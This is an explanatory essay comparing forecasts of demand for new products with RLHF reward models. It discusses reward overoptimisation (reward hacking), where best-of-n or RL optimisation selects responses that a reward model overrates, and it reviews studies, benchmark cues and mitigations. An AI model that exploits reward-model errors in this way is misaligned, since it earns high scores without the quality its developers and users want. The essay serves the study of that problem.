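Another approach is to drop the random term and let products differ in only one unmeasured quality. Ackerberg and Rysman think this may err in the other direction, since some new products do differ from the old ones in a new way.

### What the minivan was worth

Chrysler introduced its minivan in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year. *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (Petrin, 2002) estimates buyers' gain from it as the money they would have needed to be equally well off without minivans. The table shows the average gain per buyer under four models, in 1982–84 dollars. It separates the gain that comes from how the minivan's recorded attributes compared with those of the buyer's second choice from the gain that comes from the random term.

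| Model | Average gain | From recorded attributes | From the random term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Logit, corrected for the link between price and unrecorded quality | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Mixed logit | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Mixed logit, with survey data on buyers | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

The minivan sold for $8,722, so the corrected logit implies that the average buyer would have paid about $16,100 for it. It also implies that a tenth of buyers would have needed at least $20,000 to give it up. Petrin finds this hard to believe because cheaper vehicles were on sale and Chrysler had an interest in charging what people would pay. In both logit models, buyers strongly dislike the minivan's recorded attributes and buy it only because they got an enormous random bonus.

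A little algebra shows that the logit figures owe almost nothing to the minivan itself. If a product has a share P and a dollar is worth α points, then taking the product away costs its buyers, on average,

$$-\frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\alpha P} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

dollars each, when P is small. The attributes of the product have dropped out. In other words, the buyers of any product with a small share gain about one point each, and only people's sensitivity to price determines how many dollars that is. Petrin's corrected logit puts α at 0.13 per thousand dollars, which gives about $7,700 for the minivan and would give the same for any other model of car that sold in small numbers.

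The mixed logit can explain some purchases by a strong taste for recorded attributes. But on sales data alone it estimated those tastes poorly, and it implied that the average minivan buyer earned about $99,000 a year, when a household survey put the figure at about $39,000. For the last model, Petrin required the predictions to agree with the survey data on buyers, such as an average family size of 3.86 for minivan buyers and 2.87 for all new-vehicle buyers. The survey included only 120 minivan buyers, but adding its data cut the estimated gain by more than half and reduced the random term's share of the gain to about a third.

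No one has measured the buyers' gain directly, so these figures can't be checked against it. The case for the last one is that it relies least on the random term and gets the buyers' income roughly right. Petrin had sales figures up to 1993, nine years after the launch. A forecaster in 1983 would have had none of the data on minivan buyers that brought the estimate down.

Bajari and Benkard trace such results to the random term having no upper limit, which implies that somebody will always pay any price for any product. They suggest a check that does not depend on the model. Nobody should pay more for a product than the price of a rival that offers more of every attribute. But they note that this check sets no limit for a product that is the best on any one attribute. A product with a desirable new attribute is always the best on that attribute, so the check sets no limit for the products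 where one is most needed.

### The weight that training never changes

A reward model's score has no random bonus, because it corresponds to V alone. It can still contain an unsupported value for a new attribute, as the reply that runs a command shows. Let c be 1 if a reply runs a command and 0 if it does not, and let w_c be its weight. With the weights for facts and length that training from zero produces, the score is

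$$s = 0.3 \times \text{facts} + 0.1 \times \frac{\text{words}}{100} + w_c\, c - 0.7$$

where the last number only sets A's score to 0. After each comparison, Bradley-Terry training changes the weight on commands by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta\, g\,(c^+ - c^-)$$

where η and g are the step size and the probability of the wrong answer, as before, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the entries for the preferred and rejected replies. None of A, B and C runs a command, so the bracket is always zero and w_c keeps its starting value however many comparisons the judges make.

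If w_c starts at zero, the reply that runs a command scores 2, the same as C. If w_c starts at a small random value, the reply might score 2.3 or 1.7, and whether a best-of-n system prefers it to C would depend on chance. A penalty on large weights pulls w_c back towards zero. The weight also stays where it is if both replies in every comparison run a command, because the difference is again zero. Training w_c requires judges to compare a reply that runs a command with one that doesn't.

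Setting the weight to zero means assuming that people do not care whether a reply runs a command. Train made the same assumption about the unmeasured differences between walking to a bus and walking to BART, which turned out to be worth about −2.6 points. If running a command is equally unwelcome, the reply's true score is −0.6, which is worse than A's, but the model ranks the reply level with C.

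Real reward models rarely have a separate entry for commands. The command changes many of the hidden numbers that represent the reply, and earlier comparisons have already trained the weights on those numbers for other reasons. Suppose the network represents a command partly as technical detail, and judges have tended to prefer detailed replies. The command then raises the score, although no judge has expressed a view on commands. If it adds as much as one more correct fact would, the reply scores 2.3 and beats C. The effect is exactly zero only if the command's changes to the representation have nothing in common with those that training has rewarded or penalised.

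A developer who knows that future replies will run commands can set w_c by hand, but someone must then decide how much running a command matters before anyone has judged a reply that does so.

### Asking people before they have tried it

McFadden thinks carefully structured questions about hypothetical choices have much improved forecasts for innovative products since the 1970s. The Californian vehicle survey used such questions. Jensen, Cherchi and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Potential Market for Electric Vehicles*, note that adding data on real purchases reduced the survey's forecast share for electric vehicles from 42 to 18 per cent.

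Jensen and colleagues had unusually good data on what people can say about an option before trying it. In 2012 and 2013, a Danish project lent households an electric car for three months. The same 290 people answered the same kind of survey before and after the loan, choosing between an electric car and a petrol car that differed in price, running costs, range, top speed and other attributes.

| | Before using the car | After three months |
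|---|---|---|
| Constant for an electric car | 0.258 | −4.440 |
| Weight on the electric car's range | 1.06 | 2.79 |
| Weight on battery-swap stations | 0.463 | 1.160 |
| Predicted share of new cars, 2013 | 25% | 4% |
| Predicted share of new cars, 2020 | 66% | 43% |

The actual share in 2013 was 0.3 per cent. Using the car brought the forecast much closer to that figure, but it was still more than ten times too high.

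The fall of 4.7 points in the constant overstates the change of mind, because the weight on range rose at the same time. If range is measured in hundreds of kilometres, the unit that reproduces the published forecasts, the higher weight adds about 2.6 points for a car with a range of 150 kilometres, so the net loss is about 2 points. People had apparently learned that range mattered more than they expected, and that the car had other drawbacks the survey did not describe. Even a familiar attribute can have the wrong weight, as range did here, presumably because most people in the survey knew what 150 kilometres meant but had never had to plan a week of driving within that limit.

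The forecasters could instead keep the weights and adjust the constant until the model reproduces the actual 0.3 per cent. The forecast for 2020 then falls to 2 per cent with the earlier answers and 6 per cent with the later ones. The later answers now give the higher forecast because people who have used an electric car respond more strongly to the improvements in range and charging that the forecast assumes. Jensen and colleagues do not rule out these low figures, but suspect that a fixed constant is wrong for a new technology. Sales may start slowly because few people have seen the product in use, and speed up as more people see it. Jensen and colleagues therefore combine the choice model with a model of how innovations spread, which lets the electric car's appeal grow from year to year.

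BART may be another case of slow acceptance. Access Magazine reports that about thirty years after it opened, BART carried some 313,000 trips on a weekday, more than the original forecast for 1975. But by then the district's population had grown by 34 per cent, roads were more congested and the railway had new lines, so familiarity can explain only part of the rise.

### Experiences that cannot be valued beforehand

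The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that even people who answer carefully cannot judge the value of some options in advance. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, cannot work out its taste from a description, so they cannot assign a value to eating it if that value depends on the taste. Paul applies the argument to bigger decisions, above all having a first child. People who try to decide by imagining life as a parent cannot know what that life would be like for them. The experience may also change what they care about, so even if they correctly predict how they will feel, it remains unclear whether their present or future preferences should count. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

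Elizabeth Harman and other philosophers replied in 2015 that people can learn from testimony how good an experience is without learning what it is like. If most people with similar tastes enjoy durian, that is good evidence that a newcomer will enjoy it too. Paul answers that averages may not apply to a particular person, especially when the experience changes people in different ways. Parents who say they are glad to have had children may also be reporting preferences that parenthood gave them.

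The reply seems mostly right for forecasters such as planners and developers. They usually need an average over many people, in which the individual differences that worry Paul partly cancel out. The Danish drivers' later answers are testimony in this sense. The drivers knew by then what the car was like, and these answers gave a better forecast for the whole country than their earlier ones did. Testimony requires someone who has had the experience, so it was available for electric cars in 2013 but not for BART in 1972.

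Paul's second point, about changing preferences, is harder to dismiss. A carmaker forecasting first-year sales needs to know what people will choose before they have driven the car. Their preferences after driving it seem more relevant to whether the car is good for them, because those preferences reflect what using it is like. The two sets of answers in the Danish study differ by about two points, and a developer cannot learn from any amount of feedback which set a reward model should follow.

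Many new attributes do not raise Paul's problem, because people can value them by their consequences. People who have never seen a reply that runs a command still know that losing their files would be bad and that saving ten minutes of typing would be good. If one command in a thousand deletes files, and people rate that loss at 5,000 points, the expected loss is 5 points per command, which outweighs any plausible saving of time. The calculation replaces one unknown weight with a probability and the values of two familiar outcomes. It can still go wrong if the list of consequences is incomplete, as the description of BART was for people who had to walk to the station.

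## When new options are found by searching for high scores

Engineers had designed BART before McFadden's team forecast its ridership, so errors in the team's model did not affect which design it evaluated. Best-of-n sampling and RLHF, however, select for responses that a reward model scores highly. Some responses score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. So even if the model's errors average zero over all responses, it overrates the selected ones on average.

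### How a search selects upward errors

Suppose the true values of possible responses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds a random error, also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar responses and 2 for novel ones. The expected true value of a response with score s is then

$$E[\text{value} \mid s] = \frac{s}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

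where σ is the standard deviation of the error. A familiar response that scores 1 has an expected value of 0.8, while a novel one that scores 3 has an expected value of only 0.6. If a tenth of all candidates are novel, the high scorers look like this:

| Responses scoring above | Share that are novel | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.75 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.72 | 1.49 |
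| 3 | 73% | 3.85 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 96% | 4.87 | 1.08 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 increases the average score by more than two points but lowers the average true value by 0.4, because novel responses replace familiar ones. Above 4, nearly all the responses are novel and the true value starts to rise again, but only by a fifth as much as the score. A developer who knew how uncertain each score was could correct for this before choosing.

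A learned rule can also err consistently in one direction. The rule that gives 0.3 points per fact and 0.1 per 100 words fits replies A, B and C perfectly. It gives 4.9 points to a reply with 2 facts in 5,000 words, well above C's 2. If each extra 100 words should instead lower the score by 0.2 points, the true score is −9.8. Judges would probably never see such a reply in ordinary feedback, but a search for high scores would find it.

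### The 2022 measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements of so many responses would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

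They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its original one. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of this distance, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

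where RL is reinforcement learning and α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the weight on the distance penalty.) Both curves rise at first and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that d the gain is gone. Halving β doubles the gain at the peak as well as the d at which it occurs. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

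Bigger reward models had a smaller β, and more feedback also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to random error, as in the table, and the eventual fall in true quality mostly to reward models failing outside their training data. They assume, among other things, that errors have the same spread for every response, and under their assumptions random error alone cannot make true quality fall as the score rises. But the table shows that quality can fall for a while without any systematic mistake if novel responses have larger errors.

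The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out labeling errors. Real judges may reward an answer that only looks right, and a reward model trained on their choices would have the same error.

### What newer measurements have changed

The same curve appears in systems quite different from those of 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that tune a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

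Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the value of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparisons contain no information about a response outside the feedback, and its expected value stays at the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. The gain from optimisation therefore cannot exceed

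$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is now the spread of true values, K is the KL distance allowed, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, doubling the feedback from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by less than 3 per cent.

The test of the predicted growth used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. The theory's explanation is also incomplete, because independent values would make it impossible to generalise from judged responses to unjudged ones. The reward models must have generalised in this way, since all the test prompts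 were new.

How developers pick a reward model also changes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that compare two stories and write a verdict, some of them after reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories supplied the training labels and served as the gold judge.

The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on pairs of human-written stories. But language models trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. In one experiment, a language model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 before falling to 501. A language model trained with an untrained judge of the same size and kind ended at 542.

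The verdict-only judges may have done better partly because they resembled the gold judge, which was also verdict-only and came from the same model family. A different language model judged 80 pairs of the resulting stories and preferred the one from verdict-only training in 42, just over half. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from verdict-only training opened with the same line.

Comparing reasoning judges with each other avoids the difference in format. Training with a judge that had 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better language model than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3 per cent accuracy. This is one experiment, but it suggests that developers should test a reward model by optimising against it as well as measuring its accuracy on existing responses.

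Larger judges still helped, even when they were bigger than the language model they trained. The effect of the language model's size is less clear. In the 2022 study, the two sizes tested peaked at almost the same KL distance. In the 2026 study, which used a reasoning judge, the model with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and the one with 4 billion at about step 320. These results may not conflict, since KL distance and training steps are different measures.

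### Why a low average error is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to a language model that falls far short of the best available (high regret).

For example, suppose values run from 0 to 1, and the reward model correctly scores nearly all responses at 0.5. One response is worth 0 but scores 1, and the starting model writes it once in 10,000 times. The reward model's root-mean-square error over the starting model's responses is only 0.01. Yet unrestricted optimisation makes the language model write the worthless response every time, which raises the error on its responses to 1.

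Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give conditions under which low training error does limit the damage. They prove that the average error after optimisation is at most

$$C \times \text{(root-mean-square error on the training distribution)}$$

where C, the coverage factor, is the square root of the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, taken over the training distribution. In the example, C is 100, and the limit of 100 × 0.01 = 1 is exactly the error that occurs. If every possible response made up at least one in 10,000 of the training distribution, C could never exceed 100, and a training error of 0.0001 would guarantee an error of at most 0.01 however hard the developer optimised.

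Long texts do not meet that condition. A particular 300-word reply usually has a tiny probability, so C can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. The result also requires the optimised model to produce only texts with nonzero probability under the training distribution. The training error in the formula measures how far scores are from true values, and developers cannot observe true values from comparisons alone.

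Collecting more feedback of the same kind may not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses, training finds only the best approximation for those responses. Once the language model's responses change, a different approximation is usually better.

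### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The usual remedy is the distance penalty in RLHF. In the formula Zhao derives, the penalty's weight β divides the score in the exponent, so a smaller β gives high scores more influence. In the example with one worthless response, a β of 0.1 limits that response to about 1.5 per cent of the language model's output. Halving β to 0.05 raises its share to 69 per cent. The penalty can therefore work well, but a modest reduction in its strength can undo the protection.

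The penalty's success also depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty can make true quality arbitrarily high. If errors are heavy-tailed, some language models can get unlimited reward while being no better than the starting model. These models can stay close to the starting model, because shifting a tiny amount of probability to a hugely overrated response adds little distance. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, but warn that future ones may not be.

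In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gold scores depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. Raychev and colleagues found that weaker penalties did better, with the peak gold rating rising from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. That result holds only for the range and training length they tried, but it shows that a strong penalty can prevent real improvement.

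This follows from the formula. Suppose the starting model writes an original and excellent answer once in a million responses, and the reward model correctly scores it 5 points above the rest. With β = 1, tuning multiplies its probability by about 148, so it still appears only once in about 7,000 responses. It would need a lead of 13.8 points to make up half of all responses. Lowering β to 0.3 would let the answer make up most responses, but an equally rare bad answer that the reward model overrates by 5 points would become just as common, because the penalty depends on how unusual a response is, not on its quality. In the worked example of familiar and novel responses, novelty has no bearing on true value, so a tenth of the very best responses are novel. A strict enough penalty would lose them all.

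*SAGE* (2026) describes the same effect in tasks where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Rare but correct lines of reasoning gain probability only in proportion to their starting probability, so the language model still rarely produces them. *ARMOR* (2026) similarly reports that a strong penalty suppresses useful exploration along with harmful drift.

Another weakness is that the penalty measures distance from the starting model, not from the feedback. Suppose the starting model already runs a command in 1 per cent of its replies, but no judge has seen such a reply. The penalty then hardly restrains these replies. With β = 0.1, overrating them by 0.46 points is enough to make them half of the output.

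### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model instead, using only the existing feedback. They periodically retrain it and give more weight to comparisons between responses that the current language model is likely to write. The weight on a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-)}$$

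so if both responses have become three times as likely, their comparison counts nine times as much. After each retraining, they also measure the distance penalty from the current language model and no longer from the original one.

A separate gold reward model compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. For a language model with 1 billion parameters, summaries from standard RLHF won 62.9 per cent of the comparisons, and those from the corrected method won 73.6 per cent. The gains on chat were smaller. For example, the win rate for another model rose from 66.1 to 69.5 per cent.

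The reweighting may explain less than half of the improvement. In a separate single run, standard training had a win rate of 59.6 per cent, moving the reference point of the penalty without changing the reward model raised it to 67.5, and the full method reached 71.7. The team also flattened the weights, raising each to the power 0.001 so that a few comparisons would not dominate. A comparison with an original weight of a million then counts at most 1.4 per cent more than normal. The correction may still matter, because weights for long texts can be far more extreme than a million. Milder flattening also beat standard training.

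Reweighting can make better use of comparisons that resemble the new responses, but it cannot create such comparisons. For example, if people never judged a reply that runs a command, reweighting their judgments won't show what they think of replies that do.

### Asking for feedback on the new responses

Developers can also collect comparisons of what the language model now writes, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should help if the total distance d is split evenly over k rounds and their coefficients stay the same. The gain in gold score rises by

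$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

where β is again the coefficient of their fitted curve. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so every further round adds less than the one before. The calculation leaves α unchanged, so repeated feedback does not remove the losses they attribute to random error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small language and reward models, using a gold model to score the results. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero at large distances. By the fourth, it stayed positive, and the gap between the learned and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still over-optimised somewhat.

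Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But training on only the latest batch also prevented the collapse, even though that batch was no larger than the first. So the benefit comes partly from which responses are compared, not just from having more data.

Starting each round of tuning from the original language model was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in the models' responses.

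Lost variety can also weaken the new feedback. If the language model now runs a command in every reply, pairs of new replies cannot train the weight on commands, and neither can the old comparisons. To train it, judges have to compare new replies with old ones, or the developer has to collect feedback while the language model still writes replies both with and without commands.

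## Testing predictions on kinds of option left out of the data

A developer can test how a model handles new options before any arrive by hiding part of the feedback during training and then checking the model's predictions against it. Most developers pick the hidden part at random, so it contains the same kinds of option as the training data, and often near-copies of particular training cases. The test therefore mainly measures how well the model predicts feedback on options like those it was trained on.

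### Near-copies in a random test set

Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice*, measured this problem in three published sets of travel diaries. People who keep a diary repeat journeys, make return trips and travel with their families, usually by the same mode each time. One set contained 52,265 trips by 361 people over six weeks. When Hillel held out a random tenth of these trips for testing, 96 per cent of them matched a trip in the training data by the same person or household, between the same two places and by the same mode. In the other two sets, about two thirds of the held-out trips had such a match.

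Hillel then repeated the original studies' tests with *grouped* splits, which keep all of a person's or household's trips on the same side of the split. The table shows the percentage of trips in the Dutch diaries that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Boosted decision trees | 81.4 | 61.4 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 91.4 | 58.3 |
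| Support vector machine | 79.9 | 45.2 |

The logit has too few coefficients to memorise individual trips, so its accuracy barely changed. The support vector machine uses the same similarity formula as the Gaussian process described earlier, and its accuracy fell 35 points once the matching trips were removed. The original researchers had worsened the overlap by copying each public transport trip about six times to balance the modes, which put identical trips in both the training and test sets.

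A random split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. With the London diaries, Hillel tuned boosted trees on random splits and got 83.0 per cent accuracy on those splits, but only 74.7 per cent on trips from a later year. Trees tuned on grouped splits got 75.9 per cent on those splits and 74.8 per cent on the later trips. Despite nearly equal accuracy on the later trips, the trees tuned on random splits gave worse probabilities. Their average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the mode people chose, was 0.730, compared with 0.651 for the trees tuned on grouped splits and 0.693 for a plain logit.

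Reward models have the same problem. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 prompts in its training data may have overlapped with RewardBench, the test developers then used to compare reward models. The usual check, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to search for long runs of words or characters that appear in both the training and test data, but this can miss paraphrases.

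Grouped splits stop this leakage, but they test a model on new people, not new options. Every mode in Hillel's test sets was also in the training data.

### Leaving out a whole kind of option

To test a model on novelty, the developer has to remove a whole kind of option from the training data, along with its near-duplicates.

| Leave out of training | Example | Kind of novelty it imitates |
|---|---|---|
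| One option | Every choice of the bus | A new option with familiar attributes |
| One combination of attributes | Replies with few facts and many words | New combination |
| The top of an attribute's range | Replies of 300 words or more | Out-of-range option |
| Everything after a date | Choices made since a railway opened | Whatever changed in that period |

The example of replies A, B and C shows how much a test result depends on the choice of split. Suppose the developer hides C and trains on A and B, which score 0 and 1. A nearest-neighbour rule gives C a score of 1. A sum of attribute values gives it 2, which is correct, so the sum passes the out-of-range test. But it passes with any weights that put B one point above A, and with such weights the padded reply could score anything from 0 to 2. The developer would need a separate test for new combinations. The out-of-range test also covers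 only one step beyond the data, from 5 facts to 8, so it gives little assurance about a reply with 14.

Deleting an option from choice data differs somewhat from observing choices before the option existed. If a planner removes the bus from the data, the people who took it no longer have a recorded choice, so the planner has to drop them. Before the bus service opened, those people would have been in the data as drivers or walkers. Dropping them does no harm if IIA holds, but otherwise the remaining sample has too few people who like buses.

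A new attribute is the hardest kind of novelty to imitate in a test. A developer can remove every reply that runs a command, train the model on the rest and test it on the removed replies. However, the developer already knows that commands matter and may have designed the model with them in mind, and the underlying language model was probably trained on a lot of text about commands. Success with one attribute is also weak evidence that the model will succeed with another. In the BART forecast, constants borrowed from the bus worked for two ways of reaching the railway but failed badly for the third.

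Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained 20 small models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that performance varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In another experiment, they trained small models on human feedback comparing responses for helpfulness, then used them to judge harmlessness. A developer who runs such a test should repeat it with several random starting points, because one good result may be luck.

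### The new metro line in Amsterdam

Splitting data by date can capture a real change. In July 2018 Amsterdam opened a north–south metro line and rearranged its buses and trams around it. In *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2023) fitted a logit model to the routes taken on 382,295 morning journeys before the change. They used it to predict the routes of 563,210 journeys afterwards, and compared it with another logit model fitted to those later journeys.

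Eight of the eleven coefficients differed significantly between the two models. With so much data, even small differences are statistically significant, but some were large. The constant for the metro fell from 0.84 to 0.37, and the penalty for circuity (route length divided by straight-line distance) rose from 0.43 to 0.63. The two models' predictions were still very similar.

| Measure, after the opening | Old model | Refitted model |
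|---|---|---|
| Routes predicted correctly | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Average error per route (journeys) | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| Average error per link between stops (passengers) | 328 | 302 |
| Average error in the share of each mode (percentage points) | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Part of the explanation may be that changes in the coefficients offset each other. Leaving aside travel times and transfers, the old model puts a perfectly straight metro route 1.27 points (0.84 + 0.43) ahead of a bus route twice the straight-line distance. The refitted model puts it 1.00 point (0.37 + 0.63) ahead. The metro's constant fell by 0.47, but its lead fell by only 0.27. So the old model was good enough for forecasting routes, but its coefficients may not reliably show how much passengers dislike a detour.

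The refitted model had an advantage because it was tested on the same journeys it was fitted to. The old model still did almost as well, so most of the remaining error must come from the form of the model or the description of the routes, not from the age of the data.

The task was easier than a forecast before the opening would have been. Amsterdam already had a metro, so the model had coefficients for metro travel. Dixit and colleagues also took the list of available routes from journeys people had made, and they predicted how travellers would divide among those routes, not how many would travel. When they replaced the separate coefficients for each mode with general ones, which a planner would need for an entirely new mode, the error in mode shares doubled to 0.60 points. Another version, which accounted for overlap between routes, fitted the old journeys better but did not clearly improve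 predictions of the new ones.

Buijs, Koch and Dugundji (2021), in *Using neural nets to predict transportation mode choice*, studied the same change with neural networks. The gap between their results on the old and changed transport networks was especially large for trips to and from certain areas that the new line affected. An average over the whole city can hide such a gap because many trips are unaffected.

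### A correct total with wrong parts

Near Amsterdam's central station, the model of Dixit and colleagues predicted too many passengers on one tram route and too few on a parallel one. They suspect that this is because it treated all stops within a cluster as equally easy to reach. Errors like these disappear when a planner adds the routes together. Here is an invented forecast for a new railway station:

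| Way of reaching the station | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 600 | 200 | +400 |
| By bus | 150 | 300 | −150 |
| By car | 250 | 500 | −250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The total is exactly right, but a planner who relied on the forecast would build half the parking spaces drivers need. The errors may also stop cancelling when conditions change. If a parking charge made half the drivers stop using the station, the forecast total would fall to 875 and the actual total to 750.

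Reward models can have the same problem. Zhao warns that a model can have high accuracy on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically on one group of prompts. If a reward model is right on 95 per cent of 900 ordinary pairs but only 20 per cent of 100 pairs involving commands, its overall accuracy is still 87.5 per cent.

### What benchmarks of reward models test

Public benchmarks contain responses with a known correct ranking, but their designers rarely control what feedback a reward model was trained on, so the same response may be new for one model but not for another. Razin and colleagues controlled both the training and the test data when they trained reward models on chat and tested them on mathematics, so their experiments are stronger evidence about novelty.

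RMGAP, the benchmark in which Zhou and Li match prompts to responses in different styles, has 1,097 sets of four responses. The best of the 24 models they tested picked the right response in 49.27 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This was a general language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four responses at once, but it gave the same ranking for three wordings of a prompt only 16 per cent of the time. The best single-score model was almost as accurate and gave the same ranking 58 per cent of the time. Language models wrote the responses, which differ along five dimensions of style, such as formality, so the benchmark mostly tests new combinations of familiar requests and styles.

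*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on new prompts. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts came from unreleased conversations with real users. In most of the test, a model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The best model in the published results averaged 84.1 per cent, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Many of the responses, however, are ordinary answers from well-known language models.

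Some of the high scores may also reflect superficial cues. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding such cues automatically, reports that in the safety part of RewardBench 2 an apologetic refusal always indicated whether a response was labelled correct or incorrect. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting often identified the wrong responses. The leading model scored 96.7 and 98.4 per cent on these two parts, but only 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The method found no cues in that part, although the score may be lower because the task is harder.

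RM-Bench separates style from correctness by presenting each correct and each incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Its hard pairs set a correct response in a plainer style against an incorrect one in a more elaborate style. If good responses in the training feedback were usually long and well formatted, these pairs come close to testing a combination left out of that feedback. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models did little better than guessing on the hard pairs, although the hybrid by Lee and colleagues did much better. *BiasReducer* (2026) combines these pairs with tests for other superficial qualities, including assertiveness and flattery.

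*reWordBench* (2025) changes the wording or form of existing test items in ways that should not affect the ranking, so it tests near-duplicates. Even small changes substantially reduced reward models' accuracy, sometimes to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of chat responses.

A fixed benchmark also becomes less informative as developers tune their models to it. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead draws new test cases from a large pool of prompts. It re-tested 10 reward models, and their ranking differed substantially from the one on conventional benchmarks.

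Tool calls, in which a language model runs a program or queries a database, come closest to the reply that runs a command. *ToolRM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call. Another paper with the same main title, *ToolRM* (2025), found the incorrect calls too easy to spot and built a harder version with longer tasks. Tool calls may well be a new attribute for a reward model trained only on chat. But both responses in each pair contain a call, so these tests show whether the model scores the correct call higher, not whether it predicts how much people value or fear having a call run at all.

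### Which measure to read

Ranking accuracy on pairs is the most common measure, but it poorly predicts performance when a system returns only the top response. Suppose a reward model ranks 99 of 100 responses perfectly but wrongly puts the worst one first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 98 per cent, yet best-of-100 sampling returns the worst response. For this use, developers should check the true quality of the highest-scoring responses.

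A demand forecaster should predict shares by adding up probabilities. If each of 100 commuters has a 60 per cent chance of driving and a 40 per cent chance of taking the bus, predicting "car" for everyone gives the highest accuracy but forecasts that nobody will take the bus. In one of Hillel's tests, assigning each trip to its most likely mode gave public transport 2.4 per cent of trips, when the actual share was 4.0 per cent.

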